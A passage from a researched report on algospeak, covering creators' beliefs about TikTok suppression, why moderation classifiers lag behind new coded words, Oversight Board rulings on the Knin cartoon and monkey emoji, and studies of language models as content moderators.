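Dividing views by followers also distorted the comparison. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one, but bigger accounts hardly got more views on this subject. An account with 3.6 times the followers and the same number of views has only 28% of the reach per follower, even without any suppression. The pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic, and the program picked up their videos much sooner after posting, so the videos had had less time to gain views.

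Among the same small set of accounts, those that were anti-Trump or pro-Palestinian got more likes, shares and saves per view than their opponents. So the method can detect a large gap, but it showed none in reach.

The audit could still have missed a moderate gap. Its results are compatible with one side having the greater reach in up to about three quarters of random pairs, which would matter a great deal to accounts on the other side. It included only 21 videos on immigration, from 11 accounts, too few to conclude anything. Because the audit compares one side with the other, it would also miss any suppression that affected both equally.

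It also doesn't test the creators' main belief. Ibrahim and Girmay didn't compare videos that said "kill" with videos that said "unalive", and they didn't count removals. If some of the accounts had already disguised risky words and the disguise worked, their reach would look normal. To find out whether a word reduces views, researchers would have to compare similar videos from the same account with and without the word, or TikTok would have to run the experiment itself.

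Studies of other kinds of suppression suggest that platforms can favour some content without hiding every creator who feels suppressed. A study that repeatedly tested about 25,000 US Twitter accounts found that shadow bans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots. Another study, co-written by Ibrahim, reported that TikTok's recommendations leaned towards Republican content during the 2024 US election.

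### The music festival that never happened

In August 2025, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles as code for protests against raids by US immigration officers. They believed that platforms would hide any video that mentioned the protests openly. The creator Johnny Palmadessa filmed himself in front of a marching crowd and told viewers that he had to call it a music festival or risk losing the video.

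The code made little sense as a disguise, since anyone at TikTok could watch Palmadessa explain it with protesters waving signs behind him. According to Aleksic, there was also no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests. He thinks the phrase caught on because people were unsure what the software would censor and overcorrected.

He also argues that the belief led to results that seemed to confirm it. Viewers enjoyed knowing the code, so they interacted more with "music festival" videos than with plainly worded ones about the protests. The feed favours videos that people interact with, so the coded ones spread further. Creators saw the plainly worded videos doing worse and concluded that the platforms were suppressing them.

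An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the feed tests two videos on 1,000 people each, one that uses the word "protest" and one that uses a code word for it. Fifty people comment on the plain video, and 100 comment on the coded one because they want to join in the joke. The software then shows the plain video to another 5,000 people and the coded one to another 20,000. A creator who compares the totals finds that the coded video got three and a half times as many views, and so has good reason to use the code again, even though nobody penalised the word "protest".

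Researchers use the term "algorithmic imaginary" for the way people's beliefs about software lead them to act in ways that change what it does. Weibo users may have done something similar in 2013, when they disguised words in comments even though the site didn't seem to censor comments for their content. Aleksic's explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the BBC article gives no view counts for the festival videos. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, an activist who posted one of the videos, said she had "no clue" whether the code had made any difference.

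People had some reason to use the code. Meta had openly limited political posts until earlier that year, and creators have no simple way to find out when such a policy has really ended.

### The case for plain words

In *We are going to kill "unalive"* (October 2026), the blogger Anil Dash calls on people to stop using coded words such as "unalive". He objects that platforms now shape how a whole generation talks, and that users may be imagining much of the censorship they are trying to avoid. His most practical argument concerns people who filter topics for themselves.

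A rape survivor may set an app to hide every post that contains the word "rape". "Grape", "r\*pe" and the grape emoji get past this personal keyword filter just as they would get past TikTok's, and adding "grape" to the list would also hide posts about fruit. Dash saw all three substitutes in routine use that autumn, when people were discussing a rape case at Cornell University. A writer who uses a substitute out of caution may expose people to a subject they had asked not to see.

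Dash objects to the constantly changing spellings that people adopt to please a platform. He does not object to content warnings or to abbreviations such as "SA" for sexual assault, which stay the same from one post to the next, so a reader can add them to a filter.

Disguised words also make posts harder to follow for people who are neurodivergent or have learning disabilities, according to Plumb, an interviewee in the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation*. Blind people who listen to posts through a synthetic voice may hear "le dollar bean" without the spelling that explains it.

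Creators still have serious reasons to be careful. A shadow ban or the loss of advertising income could be catastrophic for those who earn a living from their views, and Hughes and colleagues note that creators have few ways to get a decision overturned. TikTok rejected Pearlman's appeals over his Epstein videos and left "strikes" on his account that put his income at risk. News organisations have the same problem. Erika Marzano of Deutsche Welle said in *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs can get around TikTok's content moderation system* that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately.

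Dash's reply to creators who fear losing followers or money is "Okay, what if they do?" He recommends newsletters, podcasts and personal websites, which reach an audience without going through a feed. That advice is easier to follow for Dash, who publishes on his own blog, than for someone who has spent five years building an audience on TikTok.

A creator who goes back to plain words takes the risk alone, while people who filter topics gain very little until most other creators do the same. If half of the posts about a rape case still say "grape", a filter for "rape" misses that half. Dash partly answers this by urging creators to form alliances and protest loudly whenever a platform penalises one of them.

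He also suggests that creators post uncensored work and see what the platforms restrict, since some of the limits may not exist. A creator would learn very little from one video, because views vary so much for other reasons. But a few hundred creators could each make two similar videos and toss a coin to decide which one says "killed" and which says "unalived". If the plain versions did just as well on average, creators would have much less reason to keep using the code. If the plain versions did worse, the creators would still have to check that the joke hadn't made the coded versions more popular.

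## Why rules and classifiers fall behind changing words, 2018 to 2026

Platforms are slow to act on newly invented words because somebody has to notice a word, work out what it means and collect examples before software can look for it. This takes much longer than TikTok creators often imagine when they picture software reacting instantly to a forbidden word. Classifiers also go out of date, though estimates of how fast vary enormously. Some coded posts stay up for months even though the code is old and the rule already covers it.

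### One word's path through a platform

Suppose people start using "lantern" as an insult for members of a religious minority, and the word spreads to a large platform. The insult and the day counts in this table are invented.

| Step | Why it takes time | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports the word | Most people who understand it approve of it | 30 |
| Reviewers agree on its meaning | Most posts they check are about real lanterns | 15 |
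| People label examples | They need hundreds of posts, including harmless ones | 25 |
| The platform retrains its classifier or changes its rule | Staff have to test the change for false alarms | 20 |

The four steps take 90 days. If people use the word heavily for 120 days, the platform acts on it for the last 30, or 25% of that time. Halving the delay to 45 days would raise the share to 62.5%. In general, if the steps take *D* days and heavy use lasts *L* days, enforcement covers 1 − *D*/*L* of that time, or none if *D* is larger than *L*. It could cover a much smaller share of posts than of days, since many words are most popular at the start. The platform can still delete older posts, but by then most of their readers have seen them.

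A platform that takes 90 days to respond to a new coded word can still deal with words that stay in use, if it chooses to, but it has little chance against a short campaign. It would have missed the whole burst of "Google" and "Skype" as slurs on 4chan in 2016, which lasted about four days. The delay would matter far less for "unalive", which has been on TikTok since at least January 2021.

Since January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has mostly waited for a report from a user or partner organisation before removing hateful posts, according to the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026). The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta, that can overturn the company's moderation decisions. Under this policy, an insult that only people who approve of it understand may go unreported for a long time.

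Labelling is slow even when moderators know the subject well. In *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 20 expert moderators labelled 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women on the Chinese platform RedNote. They worked in five rounds. In each, reviewers rechecked a random tenth of the labels, and the moderators had to label again unless agreement exceeded 95%.

Retraining may now be the quickest step. Meta says in its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025) that it generally updates the training data for its hateful conduct classifiers every day. But these classifiers learn from human reviewers' decisions, so if reviewers keep misreading a code, new data will teach the classifiers the same mistake.

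An appeal can add far more than 90 days. The Oversight Board's emoji decision concerned two posts from May 2025. Meta removed them that July, after the Board had chosen the cases, and the Board published its ruling in February 2026.

### New words and new meanings

A classifier can fall behind when people use words that were not in its training data, or when words that were in the data change their meaning. The simple classifier described at the start of this report has no weight for an unknown word, so it ignores the word. A familiar word with a new meaning can do more damage, because the classifier treats it as evidence for the wrong answer.

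"Snowflake" has become a political insult. A classifier that learned the word from posts about the weather might give it a weight of −1. If the other words in an insulting sentence add up to −0.5, the sum is −1.5 and the probability that the post breaks a rule is 0.18. An unknown word would add nothing, so the sum would be −0.5 and the probability 0.38. Both probabilities are too low to trigger action, but the insult is harder to detect with the familiar word.

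Some words, such as "snowflake", gain a derogatory sense but keep a neutral one. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, built a lexicon of these words. They started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive words and kept 19 after strict filtering. Those 19 words have 117 meanings, 44 of them derogatory. A classifier can learn an entirely new insult from examples of the insult alone, but to handle "snowflake" it needs examples of both uses and has to learn which surrounding words distinguish them.

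Language models can also make the opposite error. Franzese and colleagues warn that these models tend to treat a word people now find offensive as if it had always been offensive, because most of their training text is recent. A model may therefore misread an old, harmless post as insulting.

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of new words using 341 pairs of sentences that differed in a single expression. One sentence in each pair used an established expression, and the other used a new one from 2020 to 2023 with the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". The researchers asked 20 models whether each sentence was hateful.

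The meaning stayed the same within each pair, so a model's answer should have too. Six of the 20 models changed their answer for more than 10% of the pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed it for 9.4%, and Google's Perspective for 2.9%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Few of the new expressions were disguises, and codes designed to mislead software would probably cause more errors.

### Old classifiers and newer posts

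Researchers usually measure how a classifier ages by training it on posts from one period and testing it on later ones. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023), Jin, Mu and colleagues did this with five collections of human-labelled posts. They first split each collection at random, so that the training and test posts came from the same period. They then split it by date, training on the oldest 70% and testing on the newest 15%. In each split, the training and test sets had the same proportion of abusive posts.

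The table gives results for two language models widely used at the time, RoBERTa for English and BERT for the other languages. The scores are F1, averaged over abusive and harmless posts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Collection | Time covered | Random split | Split by date | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian tweets, immigrants, Muslims and Roma | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
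| Spanish tweets, several kinds of hate | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Chinese Weibo comments, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

In the first collection, a version of RoBERTa trained on other hate speech data did better, but still performed poorly on the later tweets. It caught 84% of the abusive tweets with a random split but only 40% with a split by date. Its flags were slightly more reliable with the split by date, so its errors were mostly missed abuse rather than false alarms.

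The later tweets don't seem to have been inherently harder to classify. Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a language model they had not trained on any of these collections. It scored 7.2 points higher on the later tweets than on the random sample, perhaps because the later tweets contained more swearing.

A change in topic explained part of the fall, and coded language had little to do with it. Many of the later abusive tweets attacked contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television show whose name was one of the search terms used to collect the tweets. The contestants' names rarely appeared in the training data, and the classifier didn't associate them with women or with abuse. When the researchers removed words linked to particular topics, the version of RoBERTa with extra training lost 9.7 points instead of 12.9.

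Topics may also explain why the Chinese classifier held up so well over time. The researchers who built that collection had searched for general terms such as "feminism", and people discussed much the same things in 2020 as in 2012. The classifier's performance is the clearest evidence that a classifier doesn't have to decay quickly, although it comes from one subject on one site.

### When the share of hateful posts changes

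Another study, *Time of Your Hate* (2020), reports a steep fall in classifier performance in only six months, but its figures are harder to interpret. Florio, Basile and colleagues trained two classifiers on about 11,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017, then tested them on about 2,000 tweets a month about immigrants and minorities from September 2018 to February 2019. The F1 score for hateful tweets fell from 0.557 in the first month to 0.330 in the last for the better classifier, a language model called AlBERTo, and from 0.540 to 0.256 for the simpler one.

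Over the same months, the share of test tweets labelled hateful fell from 32.5% to 8.6%, which alone would lower F1. In September, AlBERTo caught 53.5% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless ones. If both rates had stayed the same, its F1 would have dropped to about 0.32 by February because there were many more harmless tweets for each hateful one. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the simpler classifier. Both figures are almost identical to the real scores.

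The fall in F1 is therefore poor evidence that the classifiers got worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones. AlBERTo's results did change, and by February it was catching 71% of hateful tweets but wrongly flagging about 24% of harmless ones.

Florio and colleagues suspect that the share of tweets labelled hateful fell partly because the labellers' guidelines used examples from earlier years. If so, both the labellers and the software were falling behind.

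A comparison on the same February tweets avoids the problem. AlBERTo's F1 was 0.330 when trained on the 11,000 older tweets and 0.429 when trained on about 10,000 from the previous five months. Combining the two sets lowered it to 0.407. Some of the gain from recent tweets may have come from matching formats, since Twitter's data service had cut off the older tweets at 140 characters. But recent examples clearly helped, and the researchers estimated that AlBERTo needed training data no more than about six months old.

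The changing share of hateful posts probably affects the results in *Hatevolution* too. On Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. One small model never detected a hateful post in any year. If it labelled every post harmless, its other scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.64, which is most of the actual drop.

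Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the models on four standard hate speech tests and on the yearly Reddit posts. Models that did well on the standard tests tended to do slightly worse on the Reddit posts, but the correlations were so weak that chance could explain them. In this study, a high score on a fixed test did not predict how well a model would perform over several years, which matters to anyone choosing a classifier.

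Wong's classifier, trained on tweets published in 2017, detected no hate speech in tweets from 2018 to 2023. Ageing may not be the only reason, because the classifier was already weak on test tweets from its original source, where its average F1 over three classes was only 0.59.

A more recent test found very little decay. For *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, and tested it on comments from 2017. They set it to catch at least 85% of toxic comments in the older data, and it caught 84.5% of those from 2017. But the share of all comments that were toxic and that the classifier missed rose by 1.2 percentage points, which could mean thousands more missed comments on a large site.

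Xin and colleagues also tried to detect such changes automatically. Their general measure of language change stayed below their chosen alarm threshold, but the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by 3.3 percentage points and set off an alarm. They then retrained the classifier on 800 comments, chosen mainly because it was likely to get them wrong, and it caught 87.8% of the later toxic comments.

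The same method worked less well on a harder collection that included posts written to fool classifiers. Retraining raised the share of hateful posts caught from 71% to 85%, but judging from the figures, the classifier also wrongly flagged about 71% of harmless posts, up from 63%. The researchers also had a large advantage over a real platform because they already had the correct labels. A platform has to wait for people to label posts, and those people first have to learn what a new code word means.

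### When the rule changes and the words don't

A platform can also make its own classifier out of date by changing a rule. When RedNote's moderators relabelled their 50,000 posts under a revised policy with new exceptions, the correct label changed for 10,000 of them, even though the text of the posts was the same.

Lu and colleagues tested a language model they had trained under the old policy. Before the policy changed, on average across four risk levels, 77% of the model's labels were correct and it found 77% of the posts at each level. After the change, these figures fell to 65% and 66%.

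Their alternative system keeps a library of 40,000 posts that moderators have already judged. It finds the 16 most similar to a new post and chooses a label by a vote among those that are similar enough. If the policy changes, moderators update the library's labels, and the software doesn't need retraining. Under the new policy, 83% of this system's labels were right, down from 85%. The comparison somewhat favors this system, because the researchers updated its library but apparently didn't retrain the other model.

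This could shorten the last step for "lantern", but not the earlier ones. Moderators would still have to learn what the word means and judge some posts that use it. Until then, the most similar posts in the library might be about real lanterns, so the system would leave the insult up. If no stored post is similar enough, the system sends the new one to a person.

### Rules about words, meanings and effects

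How quickly a rule goes out of date also depends on how the platform writes it. These examples are simplified.

| What the rule is about | Example | What a reviewer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A word | No words from a list of slurs | Is this word on the list for this country and language? |
| A meaning | No comparing people to animals because of their race | Is this post making that comparison? |
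| An effect | No posts likely to intimidate a group | How would readers here react to this post now? |

Rules about specific words are the quickest to apply and the first to need changing. A rule about a post's likely effect may never need new wording, but reviewers have to know the place, the audience and recent events to apply it. They also have to predict the effect, and two careful people can easily disagree about that.

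Meta told the Oversight Board that it draws up a list of prohibited slurs for each "market", a combination of country and language. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* shows how such a list can go wrong. In early 2025 someone used the word "tugeges" in a Facebook comment criticising a group of Kenyan voters. Meta's software removed the comment and a human reviewer upheld the removal, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta oversight body considers company's treatment of political expression in Kenya*.

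The Board overturned the decision, finding that the comment did not in itself create "an atmosphere of discriminatory exclusion and intimidation" and that the word should not have counted as a slur when the comment appeared. Most complaints about word lists concern codes the lists don't yet include, but here the list included a word that didn't belong on it, and Meta suppressed a political opinion as a result.

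Even when rules are about meaning, reviewers may still look for particular words. In December 2021 a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's cartoon *The Pied Piper*, in which the rats came from the town of Knin. Croatia's ethnic Serbs had been forcibly expelled from Knin, and the post described the townspeople as much better off once the rats had gone. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) recounts that about 40 moderators decided the post didn't break Meta's hate speech rules.

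All of the moderators spoke Croatian, so a language barrier can't explain their decision to leave the post up. The Board concluded that they had consistently looked for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. When the Board took up the case in January 2022, Meta removed the post, saying that it broke the spirit of the policy but not the letter. On 17 June 2022, the Board ruled that the post broke the letter too, because the ban on comparing people to animals already covered implicit references, although the Board acknowledged that the policy didn't say so clearly.

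The Board also found that the post broke a rule against calling for a group's exclusion, which covered support for "expelling certain groups". The cartoon celebrated a real expulsion through a fairy tale, so a reviewer could recognize this only by knowing the history and connecting it with the rats.

### The monkey emoji

By 2025 Meta's rule was much more specific, but reviewers made similar mistakes with a code Meta already knew. Its hateful conduct policy banned "comparisons to or generalizations about" animals and gave "Black people and apes or ape-like creatures" as an example. Its internal guidance for reviewers listed the monkey emoji as one that could make such a comparison.

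One of the two posts was a Facebook video from Brazil in which characters labelled "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" fought over a monkey, a reference to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. Its caption was a single monkey emoji. The other was an Instagram comment under a video condemning the racist abuse of a Black woman in Ireland. The commenter looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with "all the" monkeys, using the emoji in place of a word for people.

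Meta's software flagged both posts as possible violations but took no action. A classifier rated the Brazilian post harmless and couldn't confidently identify the Irish comment as English. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta didn't prioritize the reports for human review. A technical fault also assigned the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. When the people who had reported the posts appealed, human reviewers left both up.

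On 10 February 2026 the Board found that both posts broke the rule, based on the context around the emoji. Football fans had repeatedly compared Black players to monkeys, so the video's meaning was clear from the clubs' names and the mention of Brazilian boys. The Irish comment was a reply to a video about racism against a Black woman, which made it clear whom the monkeys stood for. The Board also considered the likely effect, and decided that the posts encouraged discrimination and hostility and that a warning label would not have been enough.

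Banning the monkey emoji itself would have been a poor solution. The Oversight Board reviewed the 150 public Facebook and Instagram posts containing the emoji that had the most engagement over a year. Most were about actual monkeys, or were memes and pranks. Even in discussions about Black people, some users were condemning racism, and others seemed to be Black people joking about themselves.

Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritize removing explicit violations, to avoid taking down innocent posts. Coded insults are rarely explicit, so the classifiers predictably miss some of them. Meta was still knowingly accepting these misses three years after the Knin decision established that implicit comparisons count as violations, and retraining the classifiers faster would not change that policy.

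The Board recommended that Meta audit its training data and keep adding new hateful uses of emoji in all languages. Meta accepted the recommendation in its response, updated in April 2026, but said only that it would consider how to share its findings with the Board confidentially, so they may never become public. No large language model had reviewed either of the two posts. Meta said that more advanced AI would adapt better to fast-changing code words and emoji, and that it would use such AI alongside its existing classifiers and human reviewers.

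## Language models as moderators, 2023 to 2026

A large language model can take a platform's written policy and a user's post as input and output whether the post breaks the policy. Older classifiers learn only from labelled posts, without the policy as input, so people usually have to label posts again when the platform changes a rule. With a language model, a moderator edits the policy and the model applies the new version to the next post.

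This removes some of the delay in dealing with new code words. But the model may still not understand them, and experiments suggest that it often won't when a word is new and the surrounding text gives few clues to its meaning.

### A policy in place of labelled examples

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built for moderation. It comes in two sizes, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The operator supplies a policy and a post, and the model produces a label and its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests that a gaming forum could write a policy for posts that discuss cheating, or a review site could write one for fake reviews. Neither would need a list of words or a collection of labelled posts.

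OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and a few short borderline examples. A policy on "lantern", the invented insult from the previous section, could define the hateful sense, exempt posts about real lanterns, and give two examples of each.

In that example, labelling posts and retraining the classifier took up the last 45 of the 90 days. If writing and testing a definition takes five days instead, the total falls to 50 days, and enforcement covers 58% of the 120 days of heavy use, up from 25%. Moderators still need the first 45 days to hear about the word and agree on its meaning, unless the model detects the insult before anyone reports it.

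OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model needs a lot of time and computing power. In some of the company's launches, this kind of safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner, its in-house version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

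This arrangement can bring back an old weakness, because a coded post that the small classifier misses never reaches the larger model. Suppose the small classifier passes on 60% of the coded posts about a subject and the larger model recognises 80% of those, so that together they catch 48%. Even a perfect larger model would raise that only to 60%. OpenAI sets its small classifiers to miss as little as possible, which should reduce the problem, but they still have to flag posts whose wording may be new to them.

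OpenAI also tested gpt-oss-safeguard and the much larger GPT-5 on several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* announced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

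### Tests on Bluesky posts

Tests on real posts suggest that general-purpose models given a written policy can find far more violations than one platform's current system. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the policy of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, and compared the models' answers on 4,000 posts with their own labels.

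One thousand of the posts were chosen at random, and the researchers judged that 2.7% of these broke a rule. Bluesky's system, which combines software with human moderators, had caught 12% of the violations without any false alarms. Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67%, and 55% of its flags were right. Gemini's F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system. The sample contained fewer than 30 rule-breaking posts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

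Models given only short definitions of the forbidden categories flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to the policy roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 by up to 25%.

More detail also makes a policy longer. Bluesky's has about 3,000 words and Meta's has more than 26,000. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI suggests a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 300 to 450 English words. The model can handle around 10,000 tokens, far fewer than Meta's policy would need.

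Models can also apply the same policy differently. When a post crudely insulted Christians, Google's Gemma 4 labelled it intolerance and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labelled it rudeness. Two of the researchers reviewed such disagreements and often couldn't agree which model had made the better decision.

Models designed for safety work did worse than general-purpose ones. Shieldstral, a 2026 model that accepts any written policy, flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of its flags were correct. Mistral, the general-purpose model it is based on, flagged about 10%, and 22% of those flags were correct.

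Majumdar and colleagues didn't select posts for coded language, and they gave the models each post without the conversation around it. Without that context, a model would have had serious difficulty interpreting the monkey emoji in the Irish Instagram comment, because readers could tell whom it insulted only from the video above.

Running Gemini 3.5 on all 4,000 posts cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents each. At that price, checking the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected from Bluesky between March and December 2025 would cost about $14 million. Prices are falling quickly, but for now a large platform has a strong reason to screen posts with a cheaper classifier first.

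### Applying every rule in a policy

A moderator may need to know exactly which rules a conversation breaks. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, with three policies for each. The first policy contains independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so that one rule can waive or tighten another. The third expresses similar rules through invented concepts that it defines, so that a model can't rely only on what it learned about safety in training.

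The table gives the share of conversations for which a model listed exactly the rules that were broken, usually about six. The last column gives the result for the same gpt-oss-safeguard model when it checked one rule at a time.

| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard (larger size) | gpt-oss-safeguard, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
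| Exceptions and conditions added | 28.7 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented concepts | 33.0 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

This is a very strict test. If a model judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 52% of the time. With 33 rules and 94% accuracy on each, it would get them all right 13% of the time. GPT-5.5 could therefore judge single rules well and still score low, and part of its decline comes from the policies getting longer.

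gpt-oss-safeguard's main difficulty was handling the whole policy at once. When it was given only the relevant parts and asked about one rule at a time, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. But with invented concepts it still reached only 8.0%, so shortening the task doesn't solve the difficulty of applying unfamiliar definitions.

Zhang and colleagues found that a common mistake was matching words in the conversation to a rule without checking who made a claim or whether the speaker was rejecting it. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot had endorsed a forbidden claim when it had only reported it. A keyword filter makes the same mistake when someone quotes an insult to condemn it.

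Some of the apparent errors may come from the test itself. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of other models determined the correct answers. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the answers they reviewed.

### Decoding familiar algospeak

Even a model that applied every rule perfectly would have to work out what a post meant. In 2024 Fillies and Paschke asked GPT-4 for the meanings of the terms they had sorted into seven classes. Without context, it got 79.4% right. It decoded all 17 respellings that form no existing word, but only about 60% of the emoji, and it took "le dollar bean" to mean "Lebanese pound". When given an example sentence for each of the 14 terms it had missed, it got 13 right, which raised the total to 98.5%.

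Several things made the task easier for GPT-4. Each prompt described the kind of change to look for, and the researchers had revised the prompts until they worked for more than half of the terms in every class. The terms were also at least two years old, and news articles had explained many of them. Fillies and Paschke suspected that the model would do worse with newer ones. Most importantly, GPT-4 didn't have to detect that a word was coded. Similarly, GPT-3 did much better with dog whistles when researchers asked what an expression "secretly" meant.

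A more realistic test uses posts that Firoozfar and colleagues collected from TikTok and Bluesky in 2025 and 2026. When the prompt did not describe how coded language works, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 correctly identified whether a post contained it between 78.5% and 82.2% of the time, compared with about 68% for the trained classifiers. Describing 11 mechanisms in the prompt raised the models' accuracy to between 82.8% and 84.3%. Descriptions from two older studies, which covered fewer mechanisms, made GPT-5.4 slightly less accurate than it was with no description.

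The models had more trouble with 800 of the Chinese Google Maps reviews Wan and colleagues gathered. Without a description, GPT-5.4 was right about 58.3% of them; always answering "no" would have been right for 51%. The description raised its accuracy to 70.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 71.9% to 80.7%. Nobody had adapted the description to Chinese, so the gain is some evidence that knowing the general mechanisms helps with codes in another language.

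Giving GPT-5.4 the full description raised the share of coded expressions it found from 48.3% to 62.3%, but lowered the share of its suggestions that were correct from 79.1% to 70.7%. Even a correctly identified expression may break no rule, as when a sex educator writes "seggs". Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of detection for initial screening, not for automatic removal.

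### Flagging a sentence and recovering its meaning

A monitor may be able to flag a suspicious sentence without understanding every word. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies and colleagues tested flagging and understanding separately on their 20 false sentences about COVID-19, such as the claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen. They first checked that GPT-4o classified all the unaltered sentences as misinformation, then had it pick the six words in each that contributed most to its answer.

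A researcher replaced words in 20 sentences by hand, starting with the most important, to make versions with about 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each sentence changed. Doing this for all seven kinds of algospeak produced 700 altered sentences.

The researchers then ran two tests on seven models, ranging from small open models to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the detection test, each model classified a sentence three times as containing misinformation or not, and the researchers used the majority answer. In the recovery test, they asked each model to restore the original words, and counted a restoration as correct if its similarity to the original exceeded 95%.

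Fillies and colleagues tested 49 pairings of a model with a kind of change. They report that as the amount of change increased, detection fell significantly in 42 pairings and recovery in 33. The paper's detailed results give slightly higher totals, 45 and 34, and the next table uses those results.

| Kind of change | Models whose detection fell significantly | Models whose recovery fell significantly |
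|---|---|---|
| Unknown spelling | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Known spelling | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Abbreviation | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Picture | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Paraphrase | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Code word | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Similar sound | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

These counts are based on a rank correlation, which measures how consistently performance fell but not how far. A steady decline from 100% to 95% is treated the same as one from 100% to zero. Respellings that form no existing word barely hindered detection, although the decline was statistically significant in five models. The researchers estimated that six of the seven models still flagged at least half of the sentences at the heaviest level of respelling. GPT-4o mini could also restore most respelled words at every level.

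Code words had a much larger effect. The researchers estimated how many it took before a model failed to recover the meaning in more than half of cases. The estimate was below one for four models and between 1.0 and 1.2 for the other three. Without any shared context, a single code word was therefore enough, or nearly enough, to make a model fail more than half the time.

The number of significant results for code words understates this effect. Recovery by Ministral 8B and Qwen3-VL seems to have dropped so far at the first code word that it could hardly decline further, which is probably why their results weren't significant. The data for these two models may also contain an error, because their estimates are identical to four decimal places for five of the seven kinds of change. The other five estimates range from 0.8 to 1.2 code words, so excluding these two models doesn't change the conclusion.

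In every model, the estimated number of code words needed to get half the sentences past detection was higher than the number needed to defeat recovery. The paper lists GPT-4o mini's detection figure as 2.7 in one table and 3.7 in another. Both are well above its recovery figure of 0.85, but neither is safe to rely on because the two tables are inconsistent.

The surrounding words may have helped models flag sentences whose coded terms they couldn't decode. A false claim about masks, brains and oxygen contains several clues, and replacing one leaves the others. The context would help less if someone used "accountant" as code in a sentence that also made sense about a real accountant.

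### What insiders understand and outsiders miss

Readers who already know a code should do much better than these models did. Fillies and colleagues describe the share of readers who understand an altered text with the curve

U(d) = 1/(1 + exp(a(d − b)))

Here *d* is the amount of change and *a* sets how steeply understanding falls. Half the readers still understand the text when *d* equals *b*. The researchers base their theory on the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation as a joint activity, and expect *b* to rise with common ground.

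In an invented example, *a* is 1.5, *d* is 3, and *b* is 4 for insiders and 1 for outsiders. The exponent for insiders is 1.5 × (3 − 4) = −1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, the share who understand is 1/1.22, or about 82%. For outsiders the exponent is 1.5 × (3 − 1) = 3. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, the share is 1/21.1, or about 5%.

| Amount of change (*d*) | Insiders who understand | Outsiders who understand |
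|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 18% |
| 3 | 82% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 18% | less than 1% |

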